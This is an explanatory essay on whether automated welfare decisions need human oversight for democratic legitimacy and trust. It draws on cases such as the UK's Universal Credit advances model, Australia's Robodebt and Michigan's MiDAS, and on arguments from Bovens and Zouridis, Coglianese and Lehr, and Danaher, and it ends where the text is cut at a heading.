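# Human oversight of automated welfare decisions, democratic legitimacy and social trust

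## Automated decisions in welfare administration

Welfare administration is the work of turning social security law into payments to particular people. An agency has to establish who qualifies for a benefit, how much each person should get and which claims need a closer look. It does this on a large scale. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311.2 billion on benefits and state pensions in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Software now does much of this work. A decision about a person is automated when software makes it and no human decides the case. When software scores, sorts or recommends and an official formally decides, this is usually called decision support. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that ordinary programmed rules are enough for either, without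 artificial intelligence.

Many people think automated welfare decisions need human oversight to be democratically legitimate and keep the public's trust. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what the software does and where officials are still involved.

### The stages of a benefit claim

Child benefit in the Netherlands is a convenient example because *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) follows it from the birth register to the payment. The benefit had just under two million claimants in 2014.

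In the first stage, long before anyone makes a claim, the legislature writes the rule. Dutch parents, for example, can receive child benefit for children under 18, and the amount changes when a child turns 6 and again at 12. Legal staff and programmers convert rules like these into instructions that a computer can execute. Governments sometimes also harmonise legal concepts or amend the law to match the algorithm.

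When the municipality registers a birth, the population register passes the details to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. Software there prepares an application for the parents to check. In a standard case, they do not have to do anything else.

Next, the system selects claims for checking. A civil servant takes over if the software has flagged the case as a potential fraud risk, or if the case has an international element, such as a child born abroad, and the database lacks the necessary information. The software determines entitlement and sets the amount in all other cases, and in 2014 it decided 77% of cases. Later increases are automatic, and parents do not see the underlying decision unless they ask for it. The system also sends the result to a second agency, whose computers begin preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

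Problems tend to surface at the next stage, when an agency stops a payment or recovers money already paid. To correct a mistake properly, officials must often change a decision retroactively. Zouridis and his co-authors found that the systems they studied handled this badly. Once the software had stored a decision as a code, officials who withdrew it could not delete it and could only add a note that it was inaccurate. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) describes Australian debt-calculation programs whose printouts contain so many acronyms that claimants struggle to follow them. Australia also ran Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme.

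The last stage is appeal, which usually involves a person again. Dutch claimants can appeal to an independent judge, although the detailed rules that automation needs leave the judge little discretion too. Before appealing, claimants must suspect that something is wrong. In Britain, the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity, has studied Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. Most claimants manage it online, and some of the calculation is automatic, using employees' earnings data sent directly by the tax authority. CPAG is concerned that claimants often get too little information about how the department calculated their award or how to challenge it, and that those who dispute a decision face obstacles. The charity does not object to digital benefits as such. Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, sees many potential gains in digitalisation and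 attributes breaches of the rule of law to the system's design.

### Rules, risk scores and language models

Several kinds of software are used at these stages, and they fail in different ways. A fixed-rule system applies a legal formula and makes no predictions. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) gives the example of Portugal's online benefit calculators, which let citizens work out their entitlement in advance with the same formula that the administration uses. If programmers misread the law, everyone in the same position gets the same wrong answer, but a lawyer can find the error by comparing the code with the statute.

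A risk score is a number estimating how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one for Universal Credit advances, which are payments to people who cannot wait for their first regular instalment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, describes a machine-learning classifier trained on past requests with known outcomes to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. Some of its errors will be false positives, correct claims that the system flags as wrong, and careful programming cannot eliminate them entirely. Frota, an official at the International Labour Office, writes that a person can inspect an older statistical formula and replicate its result, whereas the logic of a machine-learning model exists only as learned weights. A claimant might contest a fixed rule on its legal merits, but to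 challenge a model she would need its error rates or an audit of the data behind it.

The effect of a score also depends largely on how an agency uses it. Several countries estimate which jobseekers are likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Bednarz and Zalnieriute's volume reports that a Flemish tool was 2.6 times more likely to misclassify jobseekers born abroad as high-risk. A misclassified jobseeker could be offered optional extra training, or could be required to attend programmes and sanctioned for missing them.

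Language-model assistants are the newest type. A language model produces text from patterns learned from a large body of writing, so it can answer questions in ordinary prose, but its answers can read well and still be wrong. Nava, an American public benefit corporation, built a chatbot that retrieves programme rules and explains them to caseworkers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises the evaluation, which combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios, though use tended to decline. A companion tool fills in application forms. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports encouraging early feedback from social workers, though this feedback does not measure the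 tool's effect.

These assistants work at the application stage and make no decisions, but they do affect how caseworkers understand the rules. Text analysis is also moving closer to the decision. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a page from TMF, a US federal technology fund, sets out plans to improve a medical-language tool that supports disability determinations.

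### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. When a human is in the loop, nothing takes effect until an official has decided. When a human is on the loop, they watch the system work and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, the software acts and nobody reviews the individual case, at least until the claimant complains. The EDPS definition of human oversight covers the first two positions, since it requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

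The Universal Credit advances programme contains all three. Officials are in the loop for requests that the model rates as high-risk. They review the available information and approve or decline the advance. They do not see the score, and because DWP mixes in requests from a control group, they do not know whether the model flagged the case. Both measures are meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Other requests go through automatically, so humans are out of the loop. Staff who run regular fairness assessments and can have the model retrained are roughly on the loop, although they supervise patterns across thousands of requests and do not intervene in individual cases.

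DWP states in its record that there is "no automated decision making". This is accurate for refusals, which officials always make, but harder to reconcile with the same record's mention of advances that are "approved automatically". An automatic approval is an automated decision, even if few people would want to appeal against one. The department's statement describes the model's role more accurately than it describes the programme as a whole.

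A design like this works only if the right cases reach a person. EDPS gives the example of an eligibility system that finds income records that conflict with what the applicant declared. Such a system should alert an official and hand over the case, but EDPS warns that agencies often assume this will happen when nobody has built a mechanism for it.

### From street level to system level

These arrangements developed over decades and changed how benefits agencies work. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats" as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in light of a person's circumstances. Lipsky argued that these workers in effect make policy, regardless of what the legislature intended. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*,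 examined how computers affected that discretion.

Their main case is the Dutch system of student grants. Its officials once knew many of the students and sometimes called to ask how they were doing. They also awarded young women less than young men because they assumed a young woman could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

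The agency brought in its first computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they could do little but accept or reject the computer's proposals, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in minute detail. From then on, staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and an official assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. In the reorganisation that began around 1996, the typists' jobs also started to disappear, because students entered their own data and other agencies' databases supplied the rest.

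Bovens and Zouridis call the three resulting forms street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with no discretion in individual cases |

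The "none" in the last column describes a pure type. Civil servants still decided 23% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014.

Automation shifts discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Statutes contain vague terms, and whoever writes the software must give them a definite meaning. Legal staff and designers at the student grants agency, for instance, had to decide how to treat travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Such choices affect everyone the rule covers, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one applicant. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system design as a form of rule-making, which raises the question of who holds the designers to account.

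In their 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and his colleagues found that this latitude was growing. Software developers at the Dutch fines agency worked in a separate building and proposed their own improvements, and data analysts at the tax authority looked for patterns that might identify fraud. Formally, ministers and senior managers still had to approve any new application, so they kept policy authority, the power to decide a programme's aims, whom it covers and which errors it tolerates. The researchers call for more empirical research on how closely ministers and managers examined what they approved.

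The theory is limited to large agencies that process routine cases under "if this, then that" rules, and was not meant to cover teaching or nursing. Some research also suggests that front-line staff continue to use discretion in less visible ways after automation. Caseworkers in Ontario, for example, devised elaborate work-arounds for rigid welfare software to regain their professional judgement.

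### What governments gain, and what can go wrong

Governments have respectable reasons for accepting this shift. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that automation made case processing much faster and in many respects fairer, since an individual official's prejudices no longer affect who gets a benefit. Research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found that decisions were legally sounder when expert systems supported them fully. Most of the errors arose where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily, which suggests that partial automation may be worse than either full automation or none. Automation also saves labour. For example, DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment in person before it paid an advance.

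Reducing wrong payments is the other large motive for automation. The National Audit Office reports that DWP overpaid an estimated £9.7 billion in 2025–26, or 6.0% of benefit spending excluding the state pension. DWP also underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion through official error. Some of these errors look preventable with better software. DWP overpaid £62 million because it failed to take account of claimants' income from other benefits, and the auditors have long objected that the department already has information about those benefits in its own records.

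The effect of any single tool is harder to show. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.7% to 8.5% in a year, but much of the fall was in fraud over earnings such as undeclared self-employment, which payroll data do not capture. The advances model finds risky requests about three times as effectively as random selection, but DWP told members of parliament that it had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that officials then rejected. The department also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but its estimates of that fraud, £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25, overlap too much to confirm this.

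Automated welfare decisions burden some groups more than others. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* notes that the model too often referred claimants aged 45 and over, and people who were not UK nationals, for review. DWP says the typical delay for those later approved is one day, which is a modest burden, though it falls on people who are short of money. Serbia's Social Card registry, introduced in 2022, was a far worse failure. According to Frota, it excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people, often because of outdated or misclassified data. The records listed cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap, and in one case the system treated a donation for a funeral as income. Social workers might have noticed such errors on a home visit, but they had lost much of their freedom to check.

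Bovens and Zouridis use the term "digital rigidity" for cases in which a system applies a rule perfectly and the result is still unjust. The literature review *Digital discretion* suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

Bovens and Zouridis proposed several remedies. Parliament, perhaps helped by a specialist supervisor, would review how agencies translate law into software. Agencies would publish their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens and interest groups could check them. Hardship clauses would let claimants put unusual circumstances before an official, and customer panels would help agencies refine the systems. In case-level oversight, such as the hardship clause, a human checks, changes or stops a decision about one person. In system-level oversight, legislatures, courts, auditors, agencies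 or the public control whether and how an agency uses a system at all. Either kind might make a decision more legitimate without making anyone trust it more. Democratic legitimacy is the rightfulness of power that the people subject to it can trace, question and correct, whereas trust is a belief that people can place in a system that does not deserve it.

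## Delegating policy authority to algorithms

Every agency that uses software to pay benefits has delegated some of its work. Software decides most Dutch child benefit cases, but it applies ages and amounts set by a statute that parliament can amend, so parliament keeps authority over the policy.

Full delegation would give an algorithm the policy authority as well. The algorithm could make choices without approval from any person or elected body, and none of them would have a practical way to take the authority back. Neither Dutch child benefit nor Universal Credit is close to this extreme, but it still matters because agencies can drift some way towards it by accident.

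Applying a policy is different from making one. If the law pays a supplement to households with incomes below £300 a week, a program that compares each household's income with £300 applies the policy. A program that could lower the limit to £280 whenever it predicted a budget overrun would be making policy. Households with incomes between £280 and £300 would then lose the supplement because of a change nobody had voted on.

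In practice, policy authority can pass to programmers without any legislator intending it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a benefits system in Colorado that decided claims with more than 900 rules, none of which had gone through the public comment procedure for new regulations. Some of the rules contradicted the law. The system refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which Colorado law did not allow, and it required eligibility workers to ask applicants whether they were beggars. Calo and Citron think programmers usually introduce such rules by mistake or inattention.

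### The argument for partial delegation

The argument against full delegation has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Running a welfare programme involves value choices on which citizens reasonably disagree.
2. In a democracy, such choices need authorisation from the people subject to them, usually through elected representatives who can also withdraw it.
3. Full delegation to an algorithm removes the authorisation, or removes the power to withdraw it.
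4. Governments may therefore delegate the application of welfare policy to algorithms, but must keep the authority to make it.

The conclusion does not require a human to examine every claim. A fully automated benefit can be consistent with it if parliament wrote the rule and can rewrite it. But if nobody accountable to voters approved what the risk score is meant to detect, a programme can violate it even when a caseworker handles every file.

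In *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, Hatipoğlu points out that a government hunting for fraud has to balance protecting public money against protecting people in need and respecting the dignity of claimants it treats as suspects. Data can inform that balance, but ranking the values is a political judgement. He gives a British example in which an algorithm flagged around 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and two-thirds of the high-risk referrals turned out to be legitimate. Finding one wrong claim in every three referrals might be far better than random checking would achieve. Whether the result is bad depends on how much harm a review does to people whose claims are legitimate, and on how much that harm should count.

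### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong. Its software gives each claim a risk score, and the agency reviews every claim that scores above a threshold. The agency can choose between two thresholds. With threshold A, it catches 60% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Threshold B is higher, so the agency catches 40% of the wrong claims and flags only 1% of the correct ones.

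| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught | 1,200 | 800 |
| Wrong claims missed | 800 | 1,200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 4,900 | 980 |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 20% | 45% |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 94.3% | 97.8% |

Moving from threshold A to threshold B spares 3,920 correct claimants a review but misses 400 more errors. B is also more accurate, but that alone is not enough reason to choose it. An agency that flagged nobody would classify 98% of claims correctly, more than under either threshold, and would catch no errors. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms. Few people think the two are equally bad, and the rest disagree about which is worse and by how much.

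Threshold A catches 400 more wrong claims than B but sends 3,920 more correct claimants to review, or 9.8 for each extra wrong claim caught. A person should therefore prefer A only if she thinks that catching one more wrong claim justifies reviewing almost ten correct claimants. She might think so if a review means a day's delay, as DWP says it typically does for Universal Credit advances that officials go on to approve. She might think the opposite if the agency freezes payments for two months while it investigates. Converting everything into money does not help much. If each wrong claim costs £1,000, the extra 400 errors under B cost £400,000, or about £102 for each correct claimant spared a review, and somebody still has to decide whether that is worth paying. The totals also leave out who the flagged claimants are, which matters if most of them belong to one group.

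A better model would ease the conflict. If the agency had software that caught 90% of wrong claims and flagged only one correct claim in a thousand, nobody would want A or B any more, which is a good reason to improve models. Unless the new model is perfect, though, it will still need a threshold. A designer might also propose having the algorithm learn the right ratio from officials' past decisions or from an opinion survey. This would make those officials or the survey respondents the authority on how many false alarms are acceptable, and someone would have to decide to give them that authority.

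The second premise, that these choices need democratic authorisation, is a claim about political right, and figures cannot prove it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates the quality of a system's results from the right to set its objectives. His main example is social media, where platforms greatly widened people's access to speech but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should make the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, so his evidence concerns perceived legitimacy, but the distinction applies equally to whether power is in fact rightful. Someone who thinks only good outcomes matter will reject the premise, but she will need an agreed measure of a good outcome, and the two thresholds show how hard that is to find.

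A more legalistic objection to the third premise is that a parliament could authorise the delegation by passing an act that gives an algorithm complete control of a benefit. But if parliament can repeal the act and run the benefit some other way, the delegation was conditional and so was never full. If it cannot, today's majority has taken the choice away from future voters. Much therefore depends on whether a government with the legal right to take back control could do so in practice.

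### Three problems of control

Principal-agent theory, a standard framework in political science, studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whom it cannot fully observe. Voters, ministers and senior officials are all principals. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) extends the theory to software. In the traditional version, the agent has its own interests and may shirk. Software has no interests, but its output can still differ from what the principal wanted because the training data were biased, the model was wrong or someone defined the objective badly. The paper identifies three problems that follow.

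**Assessability** is the principal's ability to understand how the agent reaches its decisions. A minister can easily follow the table above but may be unable to find out why the model gave high scores to those 4,900 correct claimants, so she may not be able to tell whether it is doing what she approved. Complex machine-learning models make this harder, because even technically trained administrators struggle to interpret them.

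**Dependency** concerns whether the principal can take the task back. As an agency comes to rely on software, the staff who used to do the work leave and take their knowledge with them. The government can still legally cancel the system but loses the means to manage without it. Outside vendors can increase this dependency because the agency may have to accept a standard product on the vendor's terms.

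**Contestability** is the ability to challenge decisions and have them corrected. Claimants need it, but Wuttke and colleagues stress that principals need it too, since complaints and appeals are one way a government learns that its agent has gone wrong. If claimants have no usable way to object, ministers may not find out about errors.

The three problems can build on each other in what the researchers call "failure by success". An agency's new system works well and saves money, so the agency extends it to more benefits and lets more staff go. By the time anyone notices a serious fault, the agency has no one left who could do the job by hand. Good performance contributes to the failure because a minister who sees only falling costs and shorter queues has no reason to intervene while it would still be easy.

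The evidence for this sequence is thin so far. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that AI in government is at an early stage. Their survey experiment measured how British people respond to descriptions of these problems, so it cannot show how often the problems occur in agencies. The framework is most useful as a list of things to check before a government claims that it could always reverse its decision.

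### Agencies that lose their expertise

American law provides a further reason to worry about dependency. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, but Congress has delegated many rules and decisions to agencies. The usual justification is that governing a complicated world takes expertise and flexibility that agencies have and a legislature lacks. Calo and Citron argue that an agency undermines this justification when it hands its work to software that its own officials do not understand, because Congress could hire the software company itself if the agency has no more insight into the system than Congress does.

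Their clearest example is Arkansas. In 2016 the state stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, and had a software company build an algorithm to do it instead. The algorithm reduced the care of an amputee because he had no "foot problems". Severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or access to a toilet. When the case reached federal court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The agency and its partners also conceded that they had missed the errors the residents' lawyers found, and had often lacked the expertise to find them.

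Michigan's unemployment agency shows how an organisation can give up its capacity on purpose. It spent close to $45 million on MiDAS, a system that officials expected to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the agency's staff. After MiDAS went live in October 2013, accusations of fraud rose fivefold, and income from fraud fines rose from $3 million to $69 million in a year. The system could take money from people's wages and tax refunds, and the agency did not check the system's findings. A later review reversed 64% of the fraud cases, and Calo and Citron cite even higher estimates of the error rate. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes.

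These cases ended up in court, and Calo and Citron acknowledge that they may be the worst examples, although they may equally be the few that came to light. They also accept that officials could in principle learn to understand the systems they use, and that courts did intervene. They propose that agencies keep using technology but adopt a tool only if it strengthens the qualities that justify giving agencies power. For example, an analyst who used software to find out which rural claimants were missing appointments would learn more about her programme.

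The argument from expertise is separate from the argument about democratic authorisation, and it is weaker outside the United States. In Britain or Australia, a minister who answers to parliament heads the department, so the department's authority rests less on expertise. Even in the United States, an agency full of experts could set a fraud threshold that voters would never have accepted. Expertise matters to the democratic argument mainly because a government cannot supervise or reverse what none of its officials understands.

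### The case for delegation

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, take a much more relaxed view. They argue that even an unusually bold use of algorithms, in which an agency lets software choose a regulation, could be constitutional. Officials would draft several possible rules and specify an objective function, a mathematical statement of the goal. The software would simulate each rule's effects and select the one that scored best.

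Coglianese and Lehr start from what American courts already allow. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and judges have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. An algorithm cannot run without a precise goal, so it should pass this test more easily than most human officials do. Courts are far more suspicious when Congress delegates to private companies, because companies have their own interests, but algorithms have none. Officials also keep control, since they can reject the software's choice, change its specification or "pull the plug". Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to a thermometer, which a food safety official can use to decide how cold to keep fish without surrendering her authority to it.

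A more general defence is that all administration involves delegation. No minister reads individual claims, and the officials who do read them have often used their discretion in ways that no voter approved. The Dutch officials who once gave young women smaller student grants had no democratic mandate for that. Coglianese and Lai add in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human judgement has well-documented flaws, individually and in groups. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Coglianese suggests that algorithms may be "more faithful agents of democratic institutions", although he worries that an automated state would show less empathy.

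Coglianese and Lehr's argument is a good answer to the view that a decision is legitimate merely because a human made it. A program that applies parliament's rule to everyone may be more democratic than a hundred officials who each apply their own. But the argument does not justify full delegation, and their scheme stops short of it, because people choose the goals, draft the options and can switch the system off. Coglianese and Lehr largely agree with their critics about who should hold policy authority, but they disagree about whether officials in real agencies still hold it.

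On that question, some of their arguments are weaker for welfare than for regulation in general. For instance, making an instruction precise does not authorise it. To choose between the two thresholds, an algorithm would need a figure for how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more error. A contractor could enter ten, which is precise, and parliament and the public might never hear of it. The thermometer comparison fails here too, because fish has a temperature that the official wants to know, but there is no corresponding fact about how many false alarms are worth one more detected error.

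An algorithm's lack of self-interest is also less reassuring when its owner can profit from its decisions, as Michigan's government stood to collect a great deal of money from MiDAS's accusations. Coglianese and Lehr concede that although officials can shut a system down, they may be able to correct a very fast one only after it has acted, which is a serious limitation for a claimant whose rent is due this week.

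Coglianese and Lehr also concede that *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) may still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that a state must let welfare recipients appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court adopted a more flexible test for disability benefits. Judges weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Coglianese and Lehr expect algorithms with low error rates to do well under this later test. They also describe legality as only one standard for judging such systems.

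### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, ministers and officials kept policy authority themselves rather than delegating it to algorithms, and they used it badly.

Australia's welfare agency calculates many benefits from a person's earnings in each fortnight, while the tax office supplies income figures for a longer period. From 2004 the agency routinely compared the two sets of records and found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. A discrepancy could mean that someone had under-reported their earnings, or only that the records covered different periods. Officials investigated only about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases a year because manual checks were expensive.

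Robodebt was meant to deal with the rest. Services Australia, the agency now responsible for the payments, dates the first pilot to early 2015 and lists several later versions under different names. An automated system began to replace the manual one in July 2016. If a recipient did not supply details of her past income, the system divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as her income in each. If she then appeared to have been overpaid, it raised a debt. The government estimated that the system could issue 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases that officials had investigated in a year.

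A simplified example shows the flaw in this averaging. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in the year, and claims no benefit while she is working. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives the full benefit. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported no earnings. If earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$400, the system calculates that she owes 13 times A$400, or A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

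The software could average everyone's income without error, but the result is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. Michigan's MiDAS used a similar method called "income spreading". Neither method involved machine learning, and a payslip would have been enough to expose the mistake in any single case. Robodebt's failure therefore had little to do with the opacity of complex models, and a more transparent algorithm would have made the same error.

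People made the decision to use Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, and Marise Payne, then minister for human services, announced in April 2015 that the government would pursue more welfare debts. The next budget projected that the scheme would recover A$1.5 billion. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the public inquiry, found that officials in the human services department knew the scheme would use income averaging and misled the cabinet by not disclosing this. She also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, because he did not look into why his department had changed its position on whether the scheme needed new legislation. Australia's anti-corruption commission later concluded that Morrison had relied on his department's advice.

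The government also reversed the burden of proof when it removed the official who investigated each discrepancy. The agency had previously gathered evidence before it claimed a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that they did not owe the money, and critics pointed out that some debts were older than the period for which the tax office asks people to keep records. The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the amount. Hatipoğlu observes that the scheme also moved work and risk onto recipients, including some who could barely use the online system. He argues that a human in the loop is therefore not enough, because a reviewer may come in too late to make a difference if the software's rules already determine what counts as suspicious and who must prove what.

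Checks outside the agency failed to stop the scheme for years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, ruled against income averaging in numerous cases. A ruling could help one recipient, but the agency kept using averaging against everyone else. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer notices, help with finding evidence and a reassessment of existing debts, but not an end to the scheme. The government did not accept court orders declaring the averaging method unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought with the help of a legal aid service.

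According to *Accountability and justice*, the report of a 2022 Senate inquiry, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement issued by a Labor government about its Liberal predecessors, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The Senate inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The scheme also saved little money. By September 2019 it had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, most of which the government later had to repay.

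Holmes's inquiry was a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, and it reported in July 2023. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from the country's financial regulator, the two central findings were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and that it did not comply with the Social Security Act's provisions on calculating income. In the preface to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Holmes describes remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and public servants willing to go to great lengths for ministers "on a quest for savings". She also describes dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

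People made the decisions at every stage of Robodebt, but the scheme is better read as lacking proper democratic authority from the start. Parliament had laid down in the Social Security Act how to calculate income, and ministers had no power to replace its method with an easier one. Cabinet members who did not know about the averaging could hardly have approved it in any meaningful sense. Elected ministers did approve the policy, the software only applied it, and the government could cancel the scheme and eventually did. Even if that satisfies the argument for partial delegation, Robodebt does not refute the argument, which treats human authority as necessary for legitimacy but not as sufficient.

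Human authority made accountability possible, but only after the event. A commission could summon and question identifiable people, and voters could remove the government that had used the scheme, which would be difficult to do with an algorithm. While the scheme was running, ministers' authority over it gave recipients very little protection, and the prospect of savings gave ministers and officials a reason not to examine it too closely.

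The 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reflect this diagnosis. Two come from the chapter on automated decisions and thirteen from the chapter on the government's lawyers. Several others concern what ministers see before they approve a budget measure. A proposal would have to state whether it needed a change in the law, and cabinet would have to receive any legal advice on that point. Ministers could still approve an unlawful scheme, but it would be much harder for them to do so unknowingly.

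## Democratic legitimacy and understandable decisions

Parliament could have made Robodebt lawful by changing the statutory method of calculating income, but recipients would still have received notices that did not explain their debts. On many theories of legitimacy, this is a separate fault, because people should be able to understand and question the decisions a government imposes on them, even if their representatives approved the policy.

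### What makes a benefit decision legitimate

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "legitimacy" in its moral sense, to mean a decision process's right to exercise authority over people. This is different from whether people believe the process has that right. For example, a claimant may repay an unlawful debt without complaint because the letter looked official, while her neighbour resents a refusal that was correct and fair. Experiments can measure people's beliefs about legitimacy but cannot show whether those beliefs are justified. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with the political philosophy on it.

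Philosophers disagree about what gives a process this right. Suppose a woman receives a benefit at the rate for single people, and the agency cuts it because it believes a partner has moved in with her. An instrumentalist judges the agency's process by its results, including how often the agency is right about who lives with whom and what good the checks do. A proceduralist looks at how the agency treated the woman, including whether it told her what evidence it had and let her reply before it cut the money. On a mixed account, both the results and the treatment matter.

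Danaher favours the mixed account because the pure versions have odd consequences. Someone who cared only about results might approve of treating witnesses cruelly if this made their evidence more accurate, while a person who cared only about procedure might have to accept a respectful hearing that clearly led to a bad decision. The disadvantage of the mixed account is that when good results and good procedure conflict, somebody has to judge how much of one to give up for the other.

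Political scientists use a related division: Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens had a say in the rule, here the rule that couples receive less than two single people. Throughput legitimacy, Danaher's main concern, depends on how the agency gets from the rule to a decision, including whether it is open about its methods and answers objections. Output legitimacy depends on whether the policy works, for example whether the money reaches people who need it. If parliament passed the rule on couples after a proper debate, and the agency applies it accurately but will not reveal its evidence, input and output legitimacy are sound but throughput legitimacy is poor.

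### Danaher's argument

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government organised by algorithms in ways that limit how people can take part. He means the term neutrally, and it covers both fully automated systems and those with a human in the loop. He considers the problem of opacity, the possibility that nobody can understand how such a system reaches its results, and sets aside the common worry that these systems collect people's data covertly.

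His model is an argument for "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, which the philosopher David Estlund set out in order to resist. Its first premise is that there are better and worse political outcomes, whatever procedure a government uses to reach them. Its second is that some people are better than others at identifying the better outcomes. The conclusion is that decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority. Estlund objects that a government must justify its procedures with reasons that are accessible to the people subject to them. Experts may be unable to provide such reasons, because they know more than they can put into words or because the public cannot follow their reasoning.

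Danaher applies the same objection to algorithms. An agency may have good reasons to prefer software, such as speed and accuracy, but it then favours a decision-maker for its superior knowledge, as an epistocracy does.

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's participation and comprehension.
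3. Reliance on these systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. In an ordinary storeroom, the books are kept together, so anyone can find one by looking through them. Amazon's software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, which is more efficient, but workers need the software to plot a route to the goods. They know what the system is for, but nobody could keep track of the stock without it. He fears that public administration could gradually become similarly dependent on software, as agencies begin with simple systems and add more complicated ones on top.

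The argument depends heavily on how much people need to understand. Danaher uses the example of software that looks for tax evaders. He thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors the software relies on, not just know that it picks out the people most likely to be evading tax, though they do not need to know the finest details. The woman whose benefit was cut would need to know more than "our system identifies likely couples", but she would not need a printout of every weight in the model. If she knew that the system had relied mainly on a bank account she shares with a man at her address, she could respond, for example, that he is her brother.

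Danaher sets the standard here because citizens are moral equals. He does not say exactly where it lies between the two extremes, and it probably varies with how the decision could affect someone.

### Whether the premises hold

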